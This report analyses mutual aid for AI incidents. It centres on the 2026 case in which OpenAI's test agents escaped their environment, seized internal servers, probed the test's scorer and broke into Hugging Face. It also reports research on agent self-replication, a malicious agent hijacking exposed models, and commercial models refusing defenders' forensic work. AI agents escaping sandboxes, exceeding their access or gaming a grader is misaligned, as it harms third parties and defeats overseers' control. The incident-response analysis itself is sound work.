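# Mutual aid for responding to AI incidents across organizations and borders

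## What is mutual aid, and which AI incidents could call for it?

Mutual aid is an arrangement made in advance under which organizations or states lend each other response capacity in an emergency. Fire departments are the usual example. Neighboring towns each buy enough engines for the fires they normally expect, and promise to send crews when a fire is too large for another town's station. FEMA's *National Incident Management System (NIMS) Guideline for Mutual Aid* (2023), a working draft from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, explains that communities borrow because most cannot afford to own everything an extreme event would require. The parties may be governments, charities or private companies. Utilities commonly have such agreements with surrounding communities, and these can cover cybersecurity help as well as power and water.

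AI developers and the companies around them now face a similar problem. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little supervision. When an agent goes wrong, or someone uses one in an attack, the incident can start at one company, run on a second company's computers and harm a third. Containing it takes response capacity: people, tools, AI models, computing power, information, and the legal or technical authority to shut something down. None of those companies is likely to have all of it.

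### Reporting, sharing, enforcement and paid help

Much of what governments and companies have built so far for AI incidents shares information but does not send people to help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is largely an attempt to distinguish terms that people in the field use interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

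Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that an incident has occurred. It is usually a legal duty, and the information goes from the company to the authority. For example, a developer might report to a regulator, by a fixed deadline, that one of its agents has entered another firm's network. Information sharing is voluntary and continuous, and information goes in all directions. Members of the Forum, for instance, agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. Older industries do the same through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), where organizations in the same sector pass each other security warnings. Both activities can help responders, but neither provides them. The Forum points out that a duty to report incidents does not create the capacity to deal with them.

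Regulatory enforcement also differs from mutual aid. An authority that fines a company for the careless security behind a breach is punishing past conduct, probably after the breach is over. Some authorities can order a company to shut down a system, which does contain an incident, but the company is then obeying an order rather than lending help.

Paid incident response comes closest to mutual aid because it also brings in skilled people. A hospital might pay a security firm a yearly retainer to keep investigators on call, and the Forum counts forensic consultants and cybersecurity contractors among the outsiders who may join a response. But the hospital owes the firm only money and never has to send its own staff to help anyone else. The firm has also promised the same investigators to many clients. In a common-cause incident, one that hits many organizations at once through a shared weakness,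 model or supplier, all those clients would call in the same week. Mutual aid has a similar problem, since organizations hit by the same incident would need their staff at home.

FEMA's definition of mutual aid includes agreements that parties make during or after an incident. Improvised help can work well, but nobody can plan on it, so a narrower definition that requires terms to be agreed beforehand is more useful for AI incidents. FEMA also excludes direct federal assistance, so a national cyber agency that sends a team to a hacked company is not giving mutual aid under its definition, even if the company sees little difference.

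### Who can see an incident, and who can stop it

Five kinds of actor are commonly involved in AI incidents. A frontier developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A cloud provider rents out computers, and an inference provider hosts and runs AI models for others; one company may do both. The victim owns the damaged systems. A CERT (computer emergency response team, also called a CSIRT) is often the national body that coordinates responses to cyber incidents. Governments support the CERTs with intelligence services, police and courts. Contracts and national laws vary widely, so the following describes only the usual arrangement.

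| Actor | What it can usually see | What it can usually switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | What its models do on systems it runs, including prompts, outputs and use of tools | Its own agents, models it hosts, customers' access to them |
| Cloud or inference provider | Which customer rents what, how much computing they use, some network traffic | Accounts, rented machines, hosted models |
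| Victim | Its own logs, altered files, misused passwords | Its own servers, passwords and network connections |
| CERT | Reports from many victims, and the patterns across them | Usually nothing directly; it advises and asks others to act |
| Government | Intelligence, mandatory reports, evidence it can compel | Whatever the law lets it seize or order others to stop |

The victim sees the damage first and can disconnect its own machines from the network, but the agent is running on someone else's computers and may carry on elsewhere. The developer could stop the agent but may not know that it has left its test environment. A CERT might connect the two if both have shared information with it.

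All this assumes that someone runs the model on purpose and can be found. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, notes that the largest models have to run in data centers, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down more easily. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so no company controls where the copies run. The developer can explain how the model behaves and perhaps help build a defense, but it can't shut down copies that others run.

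### The parts of a working arrangement

FEMA lists eighteen elements that a mutual aid agreement should address, and the U.S. Fire Administration's *Mutual Aid* gives a shorter list, from liability to operational support. Some items, such as workers' compensation, matter mostly to firefighters. An agreement for AI incidents needs eight parts, including one that is missing from FEMA's headings.

1. The activation trigger is the condition, agreed beforehand, that sets the arrangement in motion. US states send each other help through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which applies only once the governor of the stricken state has declared an emergency. States that want help earlier need a separate agreement.

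2. Request and offer covers who may ask, whom they ask, and what counts as a yes. Under what FEMA calls automatic aid there is no such step: in parts of the western United States a central dispatcher sends the nearest fire crew, whichever side of the boundary it comes from. For other deployments FEMA wants explicit authorization, because responders who arrive uninvited need supervision and get in the way. In an AI incident an uninvited helper might be a stranger poking around in compromised servers.

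3. The assets pledged are the people and things that each party is prepared to lend. FEMA advises parties to draw up an inventory before they need it. For AI the inventory could include investigators, spare computing power and defender access, meaning permission for vetted security teams to use AI models that are more capable, or refuse less, than those open to the public.

4. Command settles who directs the borrowed people, and which of their actions need the host's consent.

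5. Payment can take several forms. Parties may repay help in kind, exchange different services of equal value, or send a bill. Some agreements make the first 12 or 24 hours free. Where there is a bill, FEMA puts the usual surcharge for administration at 8 to 18 percent.

6. Liability decides who answers for mistakes. One solution that FEMA describes is to treat the helper's staff, for legal purposes, as agents of the party that asked for them. A cloud provider that cuts off an innocent customer at another company's urging would want to know the answer in advance.

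7. Confidentiality has no heading of its own in FEMA's list, perhaps because a visiting fire crew learns few trade secrets. A team investigating an AI incident may see customer data, unpatched vulnerabilities and details of a competitor's unreleased model.

8. The ending has two senses. Borrowed people go home and their passwords stop working, and a party may also leave the agreement altogether, after due notice.

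An arrangement can fail if it lacks even one of these parts. For example, a pledge of a hundred investigators does little good if the participants haven't agreed on who can request them.

### AI-enabled cyberattacks

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, people use AI to break into or damage other people's systems. Victims need the same help as in any other cyberattack, mainly investigators, software fixes, and a way to warn others with the same weakness. AI changes how much of this help is needed, because an attacker with many agents can work on many targets at once.

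An attacker's use of AI also adds two requests that a conventional response plan may not contain. One goes to the company whose model the attacker is using, which may be able to identify the account and close it. The other is for help when the defenders' own AI tools refuse their requests. A commercial model's safeguards may block an investigator who asks it to analyze malicious code, because the request resembles an attacker's. In a readiness checklist, the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, asks companies whether they could switch to computing capacity they control, without going through procurement, if their AI provider refused their material during an incident. A company that could not would have to borrow either defender access to a model or someone else's machines.

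Such attacks had already occurred by December 2026. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that searched for language models left exposed online, hijacked them, and recruited other agents into a cryptomining operation. The owners of the hijacked models are victims, but their computers are also part of the attack, so a response would need their cooperation. Some of them may not know that anything is wrong.

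### Control incidents that reach outsiders

In a control incident, one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in oversight. This working definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, on advanced AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence" (SI). An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. If an outsider hijacks an agent with hidden commands, the agencies regard the agent's resulting actions as instructed, and the case belongs with the cyberattacks. A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of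 becoming one.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which an information system is the target. An event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's network unprompted. But an agent might also make an unauthorized payment or move a piece of machinery, in which case a computer emergency team may be the wrong body to call.

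By December 2026, control incidents had affected outsiders. The gravest known example is the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 production servers there, according to IBTimes' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). In a much milder case that came to light in September, researchers said thousands of AI agents had turned an obscure German wiki into a message board, as Lacsina reported in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. Whether that meets the agencies' definition depends on what the operators had told their agents to do. The wiki's owner presumably needed only a way to learn who ran the agents and whom to ask to stop them, not an emergency team.

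Only the developer can give that kind of help. It has to halt the agent, hand over the records of what the agent did, and identify any passwords the agent obtained. The SANS checklist covers whether a company's plans address a vendor's internal test breaching its systems, including whom to call and what to request. For developers, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel for reports from affected outsiders and mechanisms to block or terminate agents rapidly. If only one side has prepared, the affected company may not get the help it needs.

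Drafting a trigger is also difficult because a victim may be unable to tell a control incident from an attack during the first hours, since the intrusion looks the same in its logs. If an arrangement covered only one of the two, the parties would be arguing about intent while the agent was still active.

### Agents that copy themselves across providers

If an agent could copy itself from one provider to another, no single company could end the incident alone. The help needed would depend on where the agent's model runs. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses agents that rely on models hosted by others. It argues that such agents could spread more easily than a frontier model could copy its own parameters elsewhere, and might be as hard to shut down as a computer virus. Because these agents would still depend on inference providers, the providers could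 try to stop them by cutting off access. They would have to recognize the same agent and act at about the same time, or it would move to a provider that had not yet acted. They would therefore need to share identifying details quickly and, harder, suspend paying customers based on a competitor's report.

An agent that carried its own small model would not need a provider. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, tested how close this is to being possible. In a simulated network of eight machines, GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread to all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed many of the individual steps but could not carry out the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end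 of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the programs, the programs were explicitly told to spread, and the target machines required no password. These are fair objections to any claim that an agent would escape by itself or get through a well-defended network. They are weaker against the narrower finding that a model can complete the whole sequence when the targets are unprotected, and many cheap household devices are badly secured. According to Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, other researchers had built a prototype AI worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help, by June.

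Outside such tests, no confirmed case of an agent copying itself across providers appears to have come to light by early December 2026. In IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of rogue agents taking over the internet as a future possibility. The lack of a confirmed case is only modest reassurance, since copies on unmonitored machines would be hard to find.

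If a worm spread across household devices, the useful helpers would be device makers, internet service providers and CERTs in many countries, few of which normally deal with AI developers. They might have some time to respond, because Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about a thousand in a month and about a million in two, so a response that took several weeks to organize could still help, provided someone had noticed the early copies.

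## Who helped whom when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, using a set of cybersecurity exercises called ExploitGym. The agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own on July 13, without knowing whose agents they were. A week later, OpenAI worked out that they were its own. The two companies later helped each other, but they hadn't arranged anything beforehand, and the attack was long over by the time they shared what they knew.

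The incident is unusually well documented. Hugging Face published a timeline in July, OpenAI published a long technical report in August, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, studied how the agents behaved. Those researchers did not examine OpenAI's response, though, so the dates on which OpenAI learned of events come mostly from its own account.

### From the first warnings to the public admission

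OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, which the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop. On July 4, the agents overloaded Artifactory, which supplied their software packages, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw on July 6, and restarted the tests on July 7. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating.

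By July 8 agents were on the internet again. The earliest action Hugging Face later recovered dates from 02:28 UTC on July 9. Agents first extracted data from its production systems early on Saturday, July 11, and were running their own commands there by the afternoon. Within another 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. The last recovered action came at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the security team had cut off network access.

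Hugging Face's engineers recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to the excerpts skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. A daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 of them on July 11. More than a quarter came on July 9 and 10, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents were mostly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. The only customer content they reached was five datasets of solutions to security exercises.

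Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model the system used. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data.

On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity inside its network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, not yet aware of any connection to Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so it could revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its response. In its own evidence, it had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced on July 21 that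 it was responsible.

| Date | What Hugging Face's staff knew | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| July 5–7 | Nothing | Agents had taken over an internal service |
| July 8–10 | Nothing | Nothing of the new escape, although the agents' messages were on OpenAI's own server |
| July 11–13 | An intruder was in the production systems | Nothing of the intrusion |
| July 16–17 | An AI agent did it, apparently built on a security-research tool; owner unknown | Someone's agent had attacked Hugging Face |
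| July 19 | No change | OpenAI's agents had broken into its own infrastructure |
| July 20 | The agents were probably OpenAI's | The same |

Accounts differ on the date of first contact. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which drew on a talk that OpenAI gave in early August, puts it on July 16, while OpenAI's later report puts it on July 17. The larger disagreement is over when OpenAI knew its agent was the source. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, two people told Reuters that OpenAI realized this on July 16, after reading Hugging Face's announcement. If they were right, OpenAI waited about four days before telling Hugging Face. The technical report contradicts them, as does the August talk, as summarized in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*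 (2026). OpenAI's date of July 20 seems more likely because it comes with a specific account of how the credentials matched, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in the later date.

### What earlier contact would have changed

A call to OpenAI on the first weekend could have shortened the attack, because Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but only OpenAI could stop them from running. On July 19, OpenAI's responders halted the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. At that pace, if they had received a report on the evening of Saturday, July 11, they would have halted the agents early on Sunday, about a day and a half before Hugging Face cut the agents off. This estimate is optimistic, because the July 19 alert came from OpenAI's own tool and pointed to particular systems. A stranger's complaint might have sat in a support inbox until Monday.

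Hugging Face also didn't know whom to call. It recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine while fighting the intrusion, and it is unclear when anyone there first noticed OpenAI's server name in the evidence. Another clue was that the agents took the answers to ExploitGym, which few organizations would have much use for. A message to the security teams of half a dozen frontier developers might have reached the right one. For that to work, Hugging Face would have needed a list of contacts, and each developer would have had to search its own tests when asked. OpenAI might have searched and still wrongly answered no, since its staff had already looked at one of these tests in June and let it continue.

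July 17 was an easier opportunity because the companies were already talking. OpenAI could have asked for technical traces of the attacker and checked them against its own systems. It might have recognized its own server if Hugging Face had found the server's name by that point. Hugging Face would have gained little from the extra three days beyond learning that it was probably not dealing with a criminal. OpenAI had more to gain because its tests were still running. On July 19, agents broke further into OpenAI's infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. That day, agents running another unreleased model also regained administrator access with material left over from the earlier activity. If OpenAI had made the connection on July 17 and stopped the tests, it would probably have avoided this second round of damage.

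Both companies have since focused on noticing such incidents sooner. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools had produced warnings, but nobody had given them a high enough priority or connected them. Serious alerts there now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's most severe alerts also go out around the clock, and its teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, in which case Hugging Face would have needed no help. That calculation deserves some caution because it applies an improved system to an incident its designers had already studied.

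OpenAI's new procedure also assigns responsibility for telling affected parties, which would speed up a warning once OpenAI understood what its agents had done. In July, by its own account, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it found the evidence, so almost all of the delay came before the discovery. A rule requiring companies to notify victims within, say, 24 hours of discovery would have made no difference.

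### The companies in between

JFrog received the earliest notice, one day after OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory and ten days after the takeover itself. The notice concerned a product flaw, which software companies have well-established ways of reporting. OpenAI and JFrog then reproduced the problems and tested the fixes. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, found eight separate vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in JFrog's release notes. This helped everyone else who runs Artifactory, but it gave Hugging Face no warning, because JFrog had learned about a flaw in its software and had no reason to suspect that the agents would soon attack another company.

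Modal, a cloud provider, was involved because one of its customers had left an application open to the internet. The agents took over the customer's part of the system on July 9 and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed on July 28 that the agents had compromised a customer's assets, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Modal's own platform remained secure. For two days before the break-in at Hugging Face, evidence of the attack was on a machine whose owner probably didn't know anything was wrong. Modal could presumably have disconnected that machine if someone had asked.

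Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack using logs from the same machine. A prior agreement could have settled who was allowed to copy those logs and required the machine's owner to preserve them. Without one, a responder has to decide during an attack whether to enter another victim's computer.

Another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, runs a storage service. Agents used a leaked password to store files in one user's account there from July 9 to 13. OpenAI found no sign of harm to the service itself, but the account mattered to the investigation because OpenAI and Hugging Face had found it independently. If both had contacted Organization 1, it could have put them in touch with each other.

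In a July 28 update to its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two. OpenAI was still notifying the services' owners, 15 days after the attack ended. Notifying them may have taken less priority because the damage to them seems to have been slight, but the owners could hardly judge the damage for themselves until someone told them about the incident.

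OpenAI also worked with the security firm CrowdStrike, and Hugging Face used outside forensic investigators. METR and Redwood took no payment for their study, which was meant to understand the agents' behavior rather than contain the incident. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account of the incident and gave Hugging Face's staff defender access. Hugging Face supplied the evidence that let OpenAI identify its own agents. All of this was improvised and depended heavily on the victim's goodwill, since a company that suspected a rival of spying might have turned to its lawyers instead. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as believing there was "no malicious intent".

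### Why commercial models refused to examine the evidence

During its investigation, Hugging Face most clearly lacked help from a capable AI model that would read the evidence. There were more than 17,000 recorded events, too many to go through by hand, so the staff wanted AI agents to work out their order, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, whose safety systems blocked the requests. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

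The evidence consisted of real attack commands and malicious code, so the requests looked like an attacker's. A provider can tell an investigator from a criminal only if it knows who is asking and why, which is hard to establish reliably during an emergency. Hugging Face complained that the attacker's agents had not been restricted by safeguards like those on commercial models, but said it was not arguing against those safeguards.

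Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that also appears in Zhou and Freeman's tests. They ran a compressed version on the company's own computers, where no provider could refuse the work and the evidence, including working passwords, stayed inside the company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis also helped with the cleanup. Much of the agents' traffic was encoded, and a simple search of the logs found only about a quarter as many stolen secrets as the investigators found after decoding it. A company that relied on the simple search could have left many stolen passwords in use.

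It is less clear whether the refusals prolonged the attack. Hugging Face describes them as an obstacle to analyzing the logs, so by its account they slowed the investigation but perhaps not the containment. But *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the Chinese model helped end the attack two days after Hugging Face detected it.

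Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American company needed a Chinese model to investigate an attack by American ones. For mutual aid, it matters more that Hugging Face had the computers and staff to run a large model itself. A hospital or town government would probably lack both and have to borrow them. On July 21, eight days after the attack ended, OpenAI announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its program for defenders.

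The refusals may have been another missed opportunity. A customer who suddenly submits thousands of attack records is either a criminal or a victim, and either way a phone call from the provider would be worthwhile. If noze's identification is right, the provider was Anthropic, which could not have known that the agents were OpenAI's but could have offered help.

### Police, CERTs and the wider public

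Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, Reuters identified the agency as the FBI and reported that the bureau heard about the attack before OpenAI noticed anything. But in OpenAI's account, the two companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents by comparing credentials, without help from the police or any cyber agency.

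In public, CERTs and sharing centers only issued warnings. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national team, published *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) on July 21, based on Hugging Face's announcement five days earlier. On July 24, OT-ISAC, a sharing center for organizations that run industrial equipment, sent its members *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), noting that it had confirmed no direct relevance to their systems. Such notices can prompt readers to change their passwords, but these two offered no staff or tools and came more than a week after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion.

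A CERT could have done more if both companies had reported to it. If OpenAI had reported on July 6 that agents had taken over its Artifactory server, and Hugging Face had later sent in the server names it found in its evidence, the same server would have appeared in both reports. OpenAI had told JFrog about the flaw, but such reports do not normally name the customer's server.

Other public bodies later asked for explanations. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that 15 state attorneys general sent a letter in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, complained that policymakers were relying on whatever the companies chose to disclose. It suggested that Congress ask when OpenAI had notified Hugging Face and what internal rules governed such notices.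 OpenAI's August report answers the first question in some detail, but on the second it mostly describes rules the company is now writing.

### The wiki and the case for a common procedure

Hugging Face got an answer faster than the small German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents also used in 2026. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the two incidents. Beginning in May, agents made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names on the wiki, which had received around twenty edits in the previous decade. A moderator started deleting the pages, and the agents made backup copies. Some of the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", pointed to OpenAI, but anyone can choose a name like that. Outside researchers pieced the activity together, and the public learned of it in September, about four months after it began.

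The wiki's moderator had far fewer resources than Hugging Face, which employed a security team and could afford forensic specialists. Hugging Face also did business with OpenAI, and its announcement made international news. A volunteer who finds strange text on an old website has none of these advantages and would benefit most from the reporting channel that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend.

Tomer Simon of Microsoft Security previously studied how people communicate in disasters. The paper is mostly about the agents' social behavior, but it also argues that both incidents exposed poor coordination among the organizations responsible. Emergency services had a similar problem when social media multiplied the people and channels involved in a disaster. Independent responders dealt with it by agreeing on a standard operating procedure. Israeli and Jordanian responders developed one together and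 practiced cross-border coordination in a simulated earthquake.

Simon wants developers, cloud providers and regulators to agree on what counts as a reportable AI incident, how to preserve the evidence, and on what terms outsiders may examine it. Simon also wants a designated authority to coordinate the response, as he and a colleague had earlier recommended for large cyberattacks on states. OpenAI has acknowledged that no accepted standard covers the disclosure of this kind of agent behavior, and has proposed its own framework. Simon objects that one company's framework doesn't bind the others that an incident affects.

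Evidence from disaster exercises is encouraging but limited. In one exercise that Simon ran, a team using social media found 95.45 percent of the simulated casualties, while a team using only conventional methods found 86.36 percent. Those percentages match 21 and 19 casualties out of 22, so the difference may have been two people. The exercise also tested a means of communication, which is only part of what a procedure provides.

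The events of July fit Simon's argument fairly well. Agreed rules for evidence would have made the Modal customer's logs easier to obtain, and a coordinating authority might have matched OpenAI's server name before July 20. The comparison with earthquakes is weaker in one respect, because Israeli and Jordanian rescuers would both know that an earthquake had happened, while OpenAI and Hugging Face spent days investigating one incident as if it were two. A procedure that begins only when the affected parties recognize a shared emergency would therefore not have started until July 20. To start sooner, it would need to let a victim ask for help, and require developers to check their own agents, before anyone knew who was responsible.

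## How do companies and public agencies already lend each other cyber responders?

OpenAI and Hugging Face had no agreement in advance, but some organizations do have agreements to help each other with conventional cyberattacks. US electric utilities lend each other security staff, and US states lend each other all kinds of emergency workers. Governors can send National Guard units or civilian volunteers to a hacked city. In 2009, a looser group of companies, researchers and internet registries worked with more than 100 countries to cut a computer worm off from its author. The group worked out most of its rules during the response.

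| | Utilities' Cyber Mutual Assistance | Emergency Management Assistance Compact | Minnesota National Guard | Conficker Working Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Any member | A state whose governor has declared an emergency | A local government, through state officials | Anyone in the group |
| What is lent | Advice, staff, equipment | Staff and equipment of any kind | About 50 mostly part-time specialists and their equipment | Analysis, servers, the blocking of domain names |
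| Who commands | The host, presumably | The receiving state; crews keep their own leaders | The governor, through Guard officers | Nobody; members decide by consensus |
| Who pays | The recipient | The receiving state, unless the helper waives the bill | Normally the state | Each member pays its own costs |
| Liability | No published terms | Helpers count as the receiving state's agents | Normally the state's own rules | No agreed terms |
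| Secrecy | Agreement signed on joining | No specific terms | State and military rules | Personal trust, plus agreements on some data |
| Known cyber use | No public count | No public count | First activation in 2025 | One worm |

### Electric utilities

After a hurricane, a power company borrows repair crews from companies that the storm missed. The Edison Electric Institute's *Mutual Assistance 5 Things to Know* describes six regional groups through which investor-owned utilities arrange this. According to ASIS (2024), an association of security professionals, the idea of doing the same for cyberattacks came out of GridEx, a series of exercises in which the industry practices responding to attacks on the grid. One exercise took place in November 2015, and a month later hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, a group of utility chief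 executives that works with the federal government, then set up the Cyber Mutual Assistance program.

To join, a company signs a confidentiality agreement and names a coordinator. The council (ESCC) wants someone senior enough to commit the company and expert enough to understand what another company is asking for. A company that needs help has its coordinator contact one other coordinator or all of them. The help is meant to be advisory and short-term, though it can include people and equipment. According to slides that David Batz of the Edison Electric Institute presented in about 2018, helpers can work remotely, and a member can ask for help once someone has identified a serious threat or vulnerability, even if nothing has failed yet. This threshold is low and rather vague, but it causes few arguments because no company has to agree to help.

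The American Public Power Association (APPA), which represents community-owned utilities, emphasizes that members choose when and how they take part. Recipients reimburse the helpers' expenses. These terms make the program easy to join, but a member can't count on receiving any particular number of people. Storm aid is also voluntary, but a utility can usually tell from the forecast whether its own territory is safe. Cyberattacks, Batz notes, tend to come without notice and have no geographic limits. A manager who wonders whether the company will be attacked next therefore has good reason not to lend out its security staff.

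The program's most detailed public document is the ESCC's *Mutual Non-Disclosure and Use of Information Agreement* (2016). It covers nearly everything a helper might learn, including what a visitor sees on a computer screen. Members may use the information only for the program or, internally, to deal with a threat to their own systems. Without this second use, an engineer who found an attacker's tool at another utility could be breaking the agreement by searching for the same tool in their own company's systems. If a court or agency demands the information, the company must tell the other members within five business days, and may hand it over seven business days after telling them. A member can leave on ten days' notice but must keep the information secret for another ten years.

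The agreement doesn't specify who directs a helper's work or who pays if the helper breaks something. Since the help is advisory, the host presumably makes the decisions and bears most of the risk. Two companies that wanted a borrowed engineer to work on live systems would need further terms, and might have to write them during the emergency. In *Protecting America's Energy Infrastructure in Today's Cyber and Physical Threat Landscape*, Aaronson (2026) told Congress on the industry's behalf that the law also gives utilities too little protection when they follow government orders during an attack. An agency might, for example, ask a utility to leave an intruder in place so that investigators can watch.

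Membership grew from 146 organizations in about 2018 to more than 190 by April 2026, when the ESCC estimated that they served over 85 percent of US electricity and gas customers. But ASIS counts about 3,300 utilities in North America, only about 100 of which are large investor-owned companies. So most small utilities, which generally have the fewest security staff, are still outside the program. Price does not keep these utilities out, since cooperatives of any size can join for free, according to *Cyber Mutual Assistance Program*, an advisory for electric cooperatives.

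It is hard to judge how well the program works because participation is confidential and there appears to be no public record of how often members have asked for help or how often others agreed. Control Global's *Cyber Mutual Aid for Electric Utilities* argues that such aid is not yet credible for the equipment that runs power plants and substations, as opposed to office networks. It notes that the attendance list of one workshop on the subject did not clearly include specialists in that equipment. This is weak evidence, and the ESCC does ask for coordinators who know operational technology. Still, a volunteer who has never seen the host's equipment may not be much help in the first few days.

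### Agreements between states

The Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996 and all fifty states have joined, has a more formal procedure. After the governor declares an emergency, the state's emergency managers send a request describing the people or equipment they need, where, and for how long. They can make the request by phone if they confirm it in writing within 30 days. Other states reply with offers and estimated costs. The requesting state chooses an offer, and the two states sign an agreement for that mission. Afterward the helping state bills the requesting state, though it may waive the cost.

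The compact settles several matters that the utilities' agreement leaves open. Borrowed crews keep their own leaders, but the receiving state's emergency authorities direct the operation. Helpers count as agents of the receiving state for liability purposes, and they are not liable for good-faith mistakes unless they are grossly negligent or reckless. A state may hold back whatever it needs to protect itself. The compact has no specific terms on confidentiality, which hardly matters for lending boats and sandbags but would matter if states lent people to read a hospital's server logs.

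States have used the compact on a large scale for natural disasters, sending tens of thousands of people after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. There is much less record of its use for cyberattacks. The text covers man-made disasters and technological hazards, so a cyberattack can qualify, but no public tally of cyber deployments appears to exist. One obstacle may be the required emergency declaration, because a governor may hesitate to issue one over a hacked agency whose services are still running. Another is that only states are parties, so a private company would have to persuade its own state to request help on its behalf.

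The responders states might lend at least train together. Participants in Cyber Shield 2025, a large military cyber exercise, came from 38 states and territories, according to the Minnesota National Guard's *Cyber Coordination Cell* (2026).

### The National Guard in St. Paul

The National Guard is a mostly part-time military force that normally answers to state governors. Its cyber units are perhaps the best-documented example of public responders helping a city. On Friday, July 25, 2025, St. Paul, the capital of Minnesota, discovered a cyberattack, which the Guard later described as ransomware. City staff worked through the weekend with the state's technology agency and a private security company. By Tuesday, the attack had exceeded both the city's own capabilities and those available commercially, according to Governor Walz's *Emergency Executive Order 25-08* (2025), which activated the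 Guard at the city's request.

Thirteen specialists went to St. Paul, where they helped restore systems and work out what data the attack had affected, according to ASIS. Star Tribune's *Why is the National Guard deployed for St. Paul cyberattack?* reports that the team arrived within "a few hours" of the request, partly because the city had informally told the unit a day or two earlier that it might need help. The City of Saint Paul (2025) later told state legislators that 911 calls went through without interruption and that employees were paid on time. This is the city's own account, and the Guard team was one of several groups working on the problem.

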